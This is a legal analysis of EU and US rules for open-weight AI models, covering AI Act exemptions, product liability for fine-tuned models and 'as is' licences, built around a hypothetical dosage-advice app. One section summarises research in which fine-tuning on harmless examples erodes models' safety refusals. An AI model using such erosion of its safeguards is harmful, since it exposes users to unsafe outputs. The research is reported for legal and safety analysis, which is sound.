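The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks and be built into many products. An AI system is what people use, such as a chatbot or a health app. Both can fall under the Act even when they are free. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as someone who develops a model and puts it on the market under their own name, "whether for payment or free of charge".

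The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat uploading a model's weights to a public repository as placing the model on the market. The developer, not the repository, is the provider. The Commission normally regards a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 2 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, just over the threshold. The Commission raised the threshold after a consultation because several of its smaller example models came from academic groups and non-profits that had trained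 them only for research. A small university model may therefore fall below it.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act gives providers four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform firms that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative. They must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary, because public weights reveal little about the training data.

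The duties that remain mostly protect authors and publishers rather than users. The small firm behind the adapted app loses its right to documentation about the model inside its product. It can still get some of this information, because the exemption applies only if the provider publishes information about the model's use, including its limitations. But if the provider says only that the model makes mistakes, the firm would not learn that the model overstates doses of a particular medicine.

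The exemption from appointing a representative could also affect compensation, because an injured person can sue a representative under the Product Liability Directive. A Chinese company that publishes an open-source model does not have to appoint one under the AI Act, so a Belgian user may have one fewer business to sue.

### Why models with systemic risk get no exemption

The most advanced models lose the exemption because the Act treats them as posing systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU market as a whole. It presumes this for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, such as one with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers of these models must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour), reduce the risks they find, report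 serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

According to the European Commission, open models deserve an exemption because they support research and innovation and are already fairly transparent. That justifies less paperwork but is a poor reason to skip safety testing. Outsiders can study public weights but have no duty to, and the publisher cannot recall the copies if someone finds something dangerous. The cybersecurity duty suits open models less well, since there is little point in protecting a file from theft when anyone can download it.

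Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to someone's health. If a systemic-risk model gave a wrong dosage that led to a fatal overdose, even indirectly through another firm's app, the model's provider would have to report it. A provider that hosts the model might find the error in its own records, but one that only publishes the weights would probably have to hear about it from the app's maker.

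Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is open to firms that build on a model, so the small firm could use it but its injured customer could not. She could complain to the authorities about the app itself, but any fine they imposed would not compensate her.

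### Licences and monetisation

To qualify for the exemption, a model needs a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it. The weights and information about the model's architecture and use must be public, but the training code and data need not be. A model can therefore qualify without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI.

The European Commission does not treat a licence as open-source if it allows only research or requires a separate agreement once a user reaches a certain size. DeepSeek V4's MIT License should qualify, but Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably does not, because large hosting businesses need Moonshot's agreement. The Commission would accept proportionate restrictions on uses that seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights, though traditional open-source definitions do not allow such restrictions.

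A provider with a suitable licence still loses the exemption if it monetises the model. Dual licensing, where academics use the model free but businesses pay, counts as monetisation. Paid support counts if people have to buy it to obtain or run the model, but not if it is optional. Advertising counts if the provider offers the model only on its own website and shows advertisements there, so the free chatbot does not qualify for the exemption even if nobody subscribes. A company that runs such a chatbot but also publishes the weights has a better argument for the exemption, because its website is not the only way to get the model.

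Requiring personal data from people who want to use the model has the same effect as charging for it, unless the provider uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. This applies even though the guidelines state that personal data is not a commodity. It could affect cautious publishers, such as a university that asks for names and email addresses before a download simply to record who has accepted its terms. The guidelines allow publishers to verify users as a safety measure, but recording acceptance is not obviously a security purpose.

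Unlike the guidelines, Recital 103 of the Act, on which the test is based, also lets providers use personal data to improve compatibility and interoperability. But it is stricter than the guidelines about paid services, because it counts technical support and other services related to the model as monetisation, without an exception for optional ones.

Under the guidelines, the company keeps the exemption for the released model because nobody has to buy hosted access to use the free weights. A court that followed the recital more closely could decide that selling access to the same model monetises it. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission wrote them and enforces these rules, so it is unlikely to act against a company that follows them.

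### Open-source systems

Article 2(12) exempts open-source systems, as opposed to models, from the whole Act unless they are high-risk, involve prohibited practices, or are covered by Article 50, which among other things requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, describes the exemption as surprisingly limited. The Act imposes few duties on other systems, so an open licence removes little beyond a general duty to help staff understand AI. In *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, Kazeeva (2026) criticises the Act for not defining open-source systems precisely, which she thinks encourages developers to release "openish" ones.

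If the adapted app counts as a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment, it would be high-risk, and an open licence would not exempt the firm from the high-risk rules. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the main rules for high-risk products of this kind until 2 August 2028.

The amended Article 25 will also affect the company that released the model. It requires a firm that makes a high-risk system to agree in writing with the supplier of any AI model inside it on the information and technical help the firm needs. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Read literally, the article would require the company to have an agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk app on its weights, even those it doesn't know about. A small firm that fine-tunes the model could hardly avoid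 needing an agreement by claiming to be the model's provider, because the Commission normally requires fine-tuning to use a third of the original training compute, which it rarely does.

A new ban on systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent also covers open-source systems. Their providers need reasonable safeguards if such images are a foreseeable result. If people get around the safeguards, what the provider must do depends partly on how it released the system. A host can block the misuse on its own servers, while a publisher of weights may be able to do little more than release a safer version.

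### Stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers commercially supplied hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must design these products securely, repair vulnerabilities and report those that attackers are exploiting. The Act would apply if hackers could read the symptoms people had typed into the adapted app, but not if the app's only fault was giving the wrong dose. It mostly excludes services that people use only through a website, but it covers a server that a phone app needs to work.

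Open-source software falls outside the Act if its maker does not monetise it. But many businesses depend on free software that no manufacturer is responsible for, so lawmakers created the category of open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular open-source software intended for commercial use. A typical example is a foundation that maintains a program many companies build into their products.

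Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and, depending on their role, report exploited vulnerabilities and serious security incidents. They do not have to meet the full requirements for manufacturers, and authorities cannot fine them for breaking the Act. The university group would not be a steward if it published its weights and moved on to other research, but it might become one if it maintained the model for years so that companies could use it.

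Under the timetable lawmakers adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, even for older products. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. As the Act is worded, these include all of stewards' duties, because the article that extends reporting to them takes effect only then.

### The General Product Safety Regulation

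The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires businesses to supply only safe consumer products. It applies where no more specific EU safety law does. It defines a product as any item meant for consumers, or likely to reach them, that is supplied "whether for consideration or not". The supply must still be part of a commercial activity, so the Regulation would probably not cover the university model.

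It is less clear whether software on its own is an "item". The Regulation requires authorities to consider a product's learning and predictive functions when they judge its safety, and the AI Act describes the Regulation as a safety net for product-related AI systems that are not high-risk. But those passages could refer only to software inside physical goods, such as talking toys. Many of the Regulation's rules, such as those on batch numbers and packaging, also suit physical goods better. The Product Liability Directive, adopted a year later, expressly includes software. That could mean that lawmakers had left software out of the Regulation, or that they wanted to remove doubt about whether it counts as a product.

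If the Regulation covers stand-alone software, the free chatbot and the adapted app are the most likely to fall under it, because consumers use them directly. The released model might too, since hobbyists run downloaded models at home. The supplier would have to analyse the risks, investigate complaints, warn users about dangers and report accidents.

The Regulation also gives consumers a rare direct right to a remedy when a business recalls a dangerous product. The business must normally offer them a choice of at least two remedies from repair, replacement and a refund. The refund must be at least the price paid, so someone who downloaded a free model isn't guaranteed any money, but a safer version could count as a replacement.

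### One release under four laws

The two safety laws have rules for open-source software, as do the Digital Content Directive, which excludes some of it from consumer rights, and the Product Liability Directive, which excludes some of it from strict liability.

| Law | What must be open | What counts against the supplier | What an open release escapes | The released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Content Directive (2019/770) | Software under a free and open-source licence | A price, or use of personal data beyond improving security, compatibility or interoperability | All the Directive's consumer rights | Outside, because downloaders give neither money nor data |
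| Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) | Software with openly shared source code that people can freely use, change and redistribute | Any commercial activity, including supply for a price or for data used more widely | Strict liability | Probably covered, because the free weights promote a paid service |
| AI Act (general-purpose models) | The licence, weights, and information about architecture and use | Monetisation or systemic risk | Documentation duties and the need for an EU representative | Probably exempt from those duties, unless it poses systemic risk |
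| Cyber Resilience Act | Source code and a free and open-source licence | Monetisation by the manufacturer | A manufacturer's duties, though a steward has lighter ones | Unclear |

The AI Act and the Product Liability Directive treat the released model differently, partly because "commercial" and "monetised" do not mean the same thing. Under the AI Act, a company can supply a model commercially without monetising it, as this company does by giving away the weights as part of its business without charging anyone to use them. Under the Product Liability Directive, a company that supplies a model commercially can be strictly liable even if it does not monetise the model, however open the licence is.

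The result under the Cyber Resilience Act is the hardest to predict. Its recitals treat a company as acting commercially if it intends to make money from the software, such as by providing a platform through which it sells other services. Selling hosted access to the same model looks similar, but the company could argue that it earns money from its servers, not the weights. If a court accepted that, the company might count as a steward, provided it supported the model over time. The Act also defines software as computer code, so it may cover the program that runs the weights but not the weights themselves.

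A company cannot assume that an exemption from one law protects it under another. Article 2(9) of the AI Act leaves other EU rules on consumer protection and product safety unaffected, and the European Commission states that its guidelines do not apply to EU liability law. A company could be exempt from writing technical documentation for its free model and still have to compensate someone the model injures.

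### How a broken safety rule can help a claimant

Safety rules can still help an injured person indirectly. Under the Product Liability Directive, a product is presumed defective if it breaches a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. A company that never adopted a copyright policy has broken the AI Act, but that breach would not help someone poisoned by bad dosage advice, because the rule protects authors. The duties for systemic-risk models are closer to safety requirements, though the company could argue that they concern dangers to society rather than one person's overdose.

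The AI Act's accuracy requirement for high-risk systems would help her more. If the adapted app is a high-risk medical device and gives inaccurate doses, she could rely on the breach of that requirement against the small firm once the rules apply in 2028. If hackers destroyed or corrupted someone's personal files, a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could have the same effect. The General Product Safety Regulation might help with a physical injury, but the presumption would help the claimant little if she has to prove that the app was unsafe to show a breach.

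Exemptions can weaken a user's legal claim without blocking it. If the released model is exempt from the documentation duties, the user cannot point to missing documents as a breach. She may also have less evidence, because the provider never had to record how it tested the model. A court can order the provider to compile information it already holds, but this does not help her if nobody ran the relevant tests.

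## Fine-tuning by intermediaries: who answers for the defect

If the adapted health app recommends a dangerous dose, the injured user usually cannot tell whether the error came from the large company's original weights or the small firm's fine-tuning, and each business has an incentive to blame the other.

### What fine-tuning can do to a model's safety

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning can undo some of that training even when the new examples are harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes models that at first complied with none of the harmful requests in a safety test. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, they complied with more than half, even when the researchers picked the examples that conflicted least with the models' safety training.

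Medical fine-tuning can have similar effects. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with medical versions built from them. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), which used 1,100 high-risk medical questions, found that medical fine-tuning did not reliably make models safer and could make their harmful answers easier to act on.

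Fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), one family of medical models was consistently safer than the models it came from, while three others were less safe. The measurements are also less reliable than their precision suggests. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes respond to safety tests with incoherent text, which automated graders judge unreliably. The apparent effect of fine-tuning can change with the choice of test or grader.

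Much of this research concerns requests that a model should refuse. A wrong dose in reply to an innocent question is a different kind of failure, and fine-tuning on good pharmacy data may well make a model's doses more accurate, but the firm that does it cannot assume that the publisher's safety tests still hold for the changed model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* recommends new safety checks after any fine-tuning, however minor. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents software for such checks, describes the developer who did the fine-tuning as best placed to measure and repair the damage. If courts treat these checks as ordinary good practice, a firm that skips them will find it hard to defend itself against a negligence claim.

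### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

Under Article 8(2) of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer.

Article 4(18) defines a substantial modification by referring to product-safety law. If that law sets no threshold, the Directive supplies its own test. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

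A firm that fine-tunes a general model to advise on medicine doses seems to meet both conditions. But if the publisher had anticipated medical fine-tuning in its risk assessment, the change would not be substantial under this test. A publisher that never assessed the risks would have anticipated no changes, so on a literal reading it could pass responsibility to modifiers more easily than a careful publisher could. Courts may try to avoid that result.

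Lawyers disagree about which safety law to consult. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that the AI Act takes precedence over the General Product Safety Regulation where both apply. The AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that was not foreseen in the initial conformity assessment, a safety check before a product goes on the market. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk rules or alter the system's intended purpose. This definition fits published weights poorly because they are a model rather than a system and do not go through such an assessment.

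In *From user to manufacturer*, Ampovska looks to the General Product Safety Regulation and medical device law for the criteria when the product is medical AI. Recital 39 partly supports this, since it names the Regulation as a source. The choice between the Regulation's test and the Directive's will often make no difference, because the two are closely similar. Hacker and Holweg report that Commission guidance treats software and apps as products under the Regulation, which reduces the doubt about whether it covers them.

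Medical device law has a lower threshold. A person who modifies a device takes on the manufacturer's obligations if the change may affect compliance. If the health app is a medical device, a hospital that retrained it on its own patients' records could take on those obligations. A doctor who used the unchanged app for a purpose its maker had not intended would not become a manufacturer, in Ampovska's view, but might be liable for malpractice. The AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but the Commission had not done so by July 2026.

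These uncertainties matter less for the adapted app, because the small firm develops a finished app and is therefore its manufacturer whether or not the fine-tuning was substantial. Article 8(2) is more important for an intermediary that fine-tunes or compresses a model commercially and republishes the weights without building anything around them.

Such an intermediary has a defence under Article 11(1)(g) if the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This defence is easy to apply to a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but a neural network has no comparable parts. Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight. Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and add a small set of new ones, but each answer depends on both. The intermediary would have to rely on tests showing that the original model makes the same mistake.

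### One third of the original compute

Under a separate rule in the AI Act, someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model can become a provider with duties of their own. According to the European Commission, this normally happens only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, the new provider has to document only its changes and the new training data.

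Suppose the original model has 70 billion parameters and took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which makes the threshold 10²⁴ operations. The small firm fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 1/48,000 of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the firm would need about 2.4 trillion tokens, far more text than any small firm has about medicines.

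A threshold this high spares thousands of small developers paperwork but is a poor measure of danger. The 100 examples in *When Safety Routing Breaks* would fall even further below it. A firm under the threshold can still be a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive.

Hacker and Holweg would treat a modification as substantial if it crosses the compute threshold or if a review of its likely consequences reveals a significantly greater risk. Anyone who became a new provider under the AI Act would then also become a new manufacturer under the Directive. A single answer for both laws would be convenient, but it depends on the risk test, because almost nobody who fine-tunes a model would count under the compute threshold alone. A firm would therefore have to investigate the risks before it knew its own legal status. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points to a more basic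 problem, that EU law does not clearly define what a model is or how much change creates a new one.

### The model as a component

The company that released the model can be liable even though it did not make the app. Article 8(1)(b) makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the component made the finished product defective and was built into it within the control of the product's manufacturer. The small firm itself chose the model and put it in the app, so that second condition is met. The firm is liable too, because the manufacturer of a finished product is liable for the defective components it builds in. In Bertuzzi's example, a car hits someone because of the AI model in its driving system, and the model's developer would be liable alongside the car manufacturer.

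The two businesses are jointly and severally liable, which means the user can recover her full damages from either, but only once. If a court awards her €60,000 and the small firm is bankrupt, she can collect the full amount from the company.

The company has two defences. Under Article 11(1)(c), it is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model. Under Article 11(1)(f), a component maker is not liable if the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design or to instructions the product's manufacturer gave the component maker. The company could argue that it released a general-purpose model and that any sensible health app would check doses against a published table. That argument would be weaker if the company's download page recommended the model for medical apps.

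If the small firm builds on the university model instead, only the firm can be liable for defects in that model. Under Recital 15, this is the rule when a manufacturer integrates open-source software that someone else supplied outside a commercial activity. A user harmed by faulty weights can therefore sue two businesses if the weights came from a company, but only one if they came from a research group. This is hard on the user, who had no say in the choice, but easier to justify for the firm, which knew where its model came from and could test it or buy insurance.

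A business that has compensated the user can seek recourse from the others liable for the same damage, under conditions set by national law. Article 14 contains no exception for free software, unlike the recital on recourse in the Digital Content Directive. The small firm could therefore try to recover the compensation from the company, even though the firm paid nothing for the weights. It has no such claim against the university group because the group is not liable.

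Article 12(2) lets very small and small software makers have their customers agree not to seek recourse against them. Lawmakers were thinking of a start-up that supplies software to a large manufacturer. Here a large company supplies the component and a small firm makes the finished product, so the provision does not help the large company. Whether it could obtain a similar waiver another way depends on national law.

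### Whether a publisher keeps control

Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer controls a modification if it makes, authorises or consents to the change. An open-source licence permits everyone to change the model, which looks like consent. If it were, the manufacturer might have to answer for every fine-tuned version, including those it had never heard of. People who modified the model would also fall outside Article 8(2), because their changes would be within the manufacturer's control. The issue is especially clear in the German government's draft law, where the test, as Ampovska describes it, is whether the modifier acted without the manufacturer's consent.

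Recital 18 suggests a narrower reading, under which a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit it. A licence goes further than a failure to prohibit, but it mainly settles copyright and does not address whether a particular change is safe. Courts will probably look for more specific approval, such as a company listing the small firm's version as its official medical model.

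A manufacturer also keeps control if it can supply software updates. The publisher of weights can post a corrected version but cannot install it on anyone's computer. Article 4(5) refers only to the ability to supply updates, so on a literal reading the publisher keeps control for as long as it can release new versions. Under Recital 51, however, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing security update when supply or installation is beyond its control, for example because the owner did not install an available update. Together, these passages suggest that a publisher can be responsible for failing to offer a correction but not for other people's failure to use it.

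Control matters when a model becomes dangerous after its release. Suppose a model states the maximum dose of a medicine correctly in 2027, and two years later regulators halve that dose. A manufacturer normally escapes liability for defects that arise after release, unless it still controls the product and the defect is the lack of an update needed for safety. If the company posts no correction, it may lose that defence, even though the Directive does not itself require anyone to issue updates. If it posts corrected weights and the small firm keeps using the old ones, the firm is the more obvious defendant.

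The company can be liable for a fault that was already in the weights on the day of release, whether or not it keeps control of them. This is so even if new weights are a different model rather than an update, as the company might argue, particularly if they have a new name. It is also so even though the small firm would usually have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing to switch to the new weights.

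Under national negligence law, a publisher may have to do more once somebody reports a fault. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to take reasonable steps against harmful autocomplete suggestions after learning of them. Hacker and Holweg think the same principle applies to AI developers and to the firms that adapt their models, and that each must do what its control over the system allows. For a publisher, that would mean correcting its download page and warning the users it can reach.

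### American rules on components and altered products

American courts have developed three doctrines for products that pass through another business on their way to the user. One of them, the component-parts doctrine, protects suppliers whose parts end up in someone else's product, because a supplier cannot be expected to monitor every product that contains its parts. According to the California Supreme Court's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), the supplier is liable only if the component was itself defective and caused the injury, or if the supplier took part in integrating it and the integration created the defect that caused the injury.

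The court also quotes the *Restatement (Third)* on raw materials, under which sand or gravel cannot be defectively designed but can be contaminated. A general-purpose model differs from sand because somebody designed it, chose its training data and decided how to test it, though its publisher would like the comparison because people can make almost anything from such a model. If the model learned wrong doses from bad data, the fault looks much like contamination.

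The mother in the Character.AI case argued that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Judge Conway thought Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. But Conway let the claim proceed because the mother also alleged that Google had contributed its own technology to the app and provided computing services without which the app could not exist. The case settled before any court finally decided the point.

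Published weights fall somewhere between the two situations Conway described. A person who downloads them gets the actual component, not just an idea to imitate, but the publisher does not help build the app. The publisher would be closer to Google's alleged position if it had also run the model for the small firm or advised on the fine-tuning.

The substantial-alteration rule comes from section 402A of the *Restatement (Second)*, which imposes liability only if the product reaches the user without substantial change. Where the seller expects someone else to process the product, the American Law Institute's commentary suggests asking whether responsibility for finding and preventing the defect has shifted to the business that processes it. A seller of raw coffee beans contaminated with arsenic would not escape liability just because the buyer roasted them. A maker of pig iron is less likely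 to be liable if its iron proves unsuitable for a child's tricycle.

A model that already recommends lethal doses when it is released resembles the poisoned beans, because fine-tuning it into a friendly health app does not remove the danger. A model that is merely too unreliable for medical advice is closer to the pig iron, because the small firm chose what to use it for and is better placed than the provider to find out whether it is good enough.

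The sophisticated-intermediary doctrine is narrower because it concerns only the duty to warn. In *Webb*, Special Electric arranged sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the country's largest manufacturer of asbestos products. William Webb, a warehouseman and driver, handled Johns-Manville pipes in the 1970s that carried no warning. Doctors diagnosed him with a fatal cancer in 2011. The jury assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18% to Special Electric and the rest to others, but the trial judge ruled for Special Electric because Johns-Manville already knew the risks.

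The California Supreme Court disagreed with the trial judge. A supplier can meet its duty to warn end users by adequately warning its customer, or by selling to a customer that knows enough about the danger. Either way, the supplier must actually and reasonably rely on the customer to warn end users. Courts consider how serious the danger is, how likely the customer is to warn end users, and whether the supplier could have warned them directly. The American Law Institute's *California Adopts Restatement's Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine* notes that the record did not establish that Special Electric relied on its customer in this way, even though the customer was an expert.

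A publisher of weights would have even more difficulty, because it often does not know who has downloaded the model and so can hardly show that it relied on a particular firm. A gated download might help if each developer had to confirm that it had read a warning about medical use. The small firm may also know a lot about medicines but nothing about an error hidden in the weights. But the publisher has no practical way to warn the app's users directly, which is a reason to let it rely on the firm.

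### Three versions of the dosage injury

Suppose an expert puts the same 1,000 dosage questions to the original model and to the finished app. If the original model gives 40 dangerous answers and the app gives 41, the fault was almost certainly in the original model. Under the Directive, the user can then claim from both the original provider and the small firm, because the firm is also liable for the component it built into its app. If the firm pays, it can seek recourse from the original provider. Hacker and Holweg would place liability on the original provider in this case, which is too simple as an account of the Directive.

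The company would probably blame the app's design for lacking a dosage check. This defence is weak if the weights give wrong answers to plain questions, because the app's design is then not the only source of the defect. In the United States, the component-parts doctrine would not protect the company in that case, because the component it supplied would itself be defective. The user would still have to persuade the court that a model is a product and that the free release was commercial.

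Now suppose the original weights give one dangerous answer and the app gives 40. The fine-tuning is the likely cause, and the company can show that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model. The small firm would normally be the only one liable in both Europe and America.

The user might still argue that the original model was defective because ordinary fine-tuning so easily made it unsafe. The Directive takes foreseeable use into account, and a company that publishes weights expects people to fine-tune them. However, Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the public can hardly expect a model to withstand all of it. A claim that the company failed to disclose a known weakness is more promising. Hacker and Holweg accept that a provider may be liable for inadequate instructions or warnings about known limitations.

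The cause may also be impossible to trace. If the original weights give 15 dangerous answers and the app gives 40, both businesses contributed to the risk, but nobody can say which one produced the answer this user followed. The firm may have failed to record which version it downloaded, or started from a copy that a stranger had already compressed and retrained.

European law protects the user well here. She has to prove that the app was defective but not which business caused the defect, because the small firm is liable for the whole app. The defect's origin matters to her mainly if the firm cannot pay. To claim from the company, she must show that the original weights were defective, though the presumption for complex cases may help her. The company can then try to prove that the defect probably arose later. An American claimant could also sue both businesses, and a jury might divide the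 fault between them as it did in *Webb*, but she would not have the Directive's presumptions against the company.

The small firm is in a worse position than the user. If it has paid her and wants to recover from the company, it must prove its case under national law, where the presumptions that helped her may not apply. It may bear the whole loss because nobody can establish the cause.

Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of original models, so that experts can test whether a fault was there before anyone modified them. Under their proposal, the law would also presume that a provider was responsible if it had not deposited its model, unless it produced other evidence. Published weights already make such tests possible if the firm knows which file it started from. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* recommends that developers record a model's ancestry and every change they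 make to it. Whether the small firm can recover anything from the company may depend on that record, a copy of the original weights and the firm's own test results.

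## Whether an "as is" licence removes the duty

The common licences for published models put the risk of using them on whoever downloads them. In practice, these clauses give the company that released the model only limited protection, because legislation and court decisions override many of them and the injured person has usually not agreed to them. If the clauses had their full effect, the company would owe nothing to anyone, however careless it had been.

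### Warranties, liability and permitted uses

*The MIT License*, which the Open Source Initiative publishes, provides software "as is", with no promise that it is of ordinary quality or suits any purpose. It also excludes the authors' liability for any claim, whether in contract, tort or otherwise. Both clauses are in capital letters.

A warranty disclaimer limits what the provider has promised. If the model outputs a recommendation for ten times the safe dose, the provider can use the disclaimer against a claim that it promised a sound model, but not against a claim that it trained or tested the model carelessly. Only the liability clause covers carelessness, by removing the claim for compensation. A use restriction forbids certain uses of the model and lets the provider end the licence of someone who ignores it, but it doesn't limit the provider's promises or liability.

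The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0* also supplies the work "as is" and excludes liability, but both clauses make an exception where the law requires otherwise. The liability clause, reproduced in ManualsLib's *License Texts*, gives deliberate acts as an example of this exception.

Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) is more restrictive. It still governs Llama 4, although Meta released a newer model under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The Llama disclaimer covers both the model and its output. The liability clause mentions product liability but excludes only lost profits and indirect, consequential, punitive and similar damages, so it is narrower than the MIT clause. The agreement also incorporates a list of forbidden uses and requires the licensee to indemnify Meta against third-party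 claims over the licensee's use or distribution of the model.

### What European law overrides

Under Article 15 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, neither a contract nor national law may limit or exclude a business's liability to the injured person. If the Directive covers the released model, the MIT clause does not protect the publisher from a claim by the user of the health app. German law normally makes donors liable only for intent and gross negligence, but a publisher should not be able to use that rule to reduce a claim under the Directive.

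The European Union's Digital Content Directive is slightly more permissive. Under Article 8(5), a trader can depart from the objective standard of quality if it specifically tells the consumer, when they make the contract, which characteristic falls short, and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this. "As is" does not identify any characteristic, and accepting a whole set of terms with one click is not separate acceptance. The small firm could come closer to meeting these conditions by making users tick a box beside the words "This app does not check doses against a published table". Even then, a user would give up only her claim that the service fails to conform in that respect, and she could still claim for an injury under the Product Liability Directive.

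Most people who download the released model fall outside the Digital Content Directive because they provide neither money nor data. Those who are consumers may have some protection under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, which covers standard terms in contracts with businesses and does not require the consumer to pay. In *Tarcău* (2015), the CJEU held that the 1993 Directive could protect a couple who had guaranteed a company's debts, although guarantors do not buy anything. Under that Directive, a term does not bind the consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The Directive's list of terms that may be unfair begins with those excluding liability when the supplier causes a consumer's death or injury.

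Whether a licence that comes with a free file is a contract depends on national law. If the licence is only a one-sided permission, the 1993 Directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts may not apply, but then the provider has no agreement in which the user gave up a claim.

Under section 309 of the German Civil Code, a business cannot use standard terms to exclude liability to a consumer for negligently causing death or injury, or for causing other damage through gross negligence. Courts apply much the same limits to contracts between businesses. If a clause excludes more than the law allows, the court strikes it out rather than narrowing it. The Apache licence's exception for whatever the law requires is unlikely to save its exclusion of liability, because German courts tend to find such phrases too vague.

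If a downloader defeats the "as is" clause, ordinary law applies instead. But if publishing weights is a donation, the lighter standard for donors still protects the publisher, so the downloader may gain little.

A provider cannot avoid these rules by choosing another country's law. The Llama agreement selects Californian law even for Europeans, who contract with Meta's Irish company, and Mistral AI's research licence selects French law. But under EU rules, a consumer keeps the mandatory protections of their home country's law if the business directs its activities there.

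In the UK, a business cannot use a contract or a notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, so neither an "as is" licence nor a notice on a download page removes that liability.

### What American law overrides

The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted for sales of goods, lets a seller remove implied warranties with words such as "as is". Some states, including Massachusetts, do not allow this for consumer goods. A provider that charges nothing may not need the disclaimer, since the implied warranty of merchantability arises from a sale.

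Injury claims are harder to exclude. Under the Code, a clause that limits compensation for injuries from consumer goods is presumed unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. Section 18 of the *Restatement (Third)* goes further for product liability by not letting a disclaimer or waiver bar or reduce an otherwise valid claim for harm to a person from a new product. The New Jersey court in *Henningsen* reached a similar result for a car's warranty in 1960. These rules help the user of an AI model only if a court accepts that the model is a product.

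A written release can be more effective against a negligence claim. American courts often enforce the releases that gym members and skiers sign. But in *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a charitable research hospital had required a patient to sign on admission. The court reasoned that the public needs hospitals and that patients have no real power to negotiate. Someone who uses a free health app because she cannot afford a doctor could make a similar argument. A hobbyist who downloads the university model would find that argument harder to make, because few people need model weights as much as patients need hospitals.

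Courts are much more willing to let businesses allocate financial losses between themselves. If the small firm has to withdraw its app and loses sales, an "as is" licence may well prevent it from recovering that money from the company that released the model.

### Why the injured person is rarely bound

The user of the adapted app has accepted at most the small firm's terms, and has probably never seen the licence for the model inside it. Under the Llama agreement, anyone who uses "any portion" of the model agrees to be bound. A firm that builds a product on the model must supply a copy of the agreement, but receiving a copy is not the same as agreeing to it.

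In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people had downloaded a free program from a web page where they could see the reference to licence terms only if they scrolled past the download button. The federal appeals court in New York held that they had not agreed to those terms. An app user has an even stronger argument that they did not agree to the model's licence, because they would have to discover which model the app uses and then find its licence on another website.

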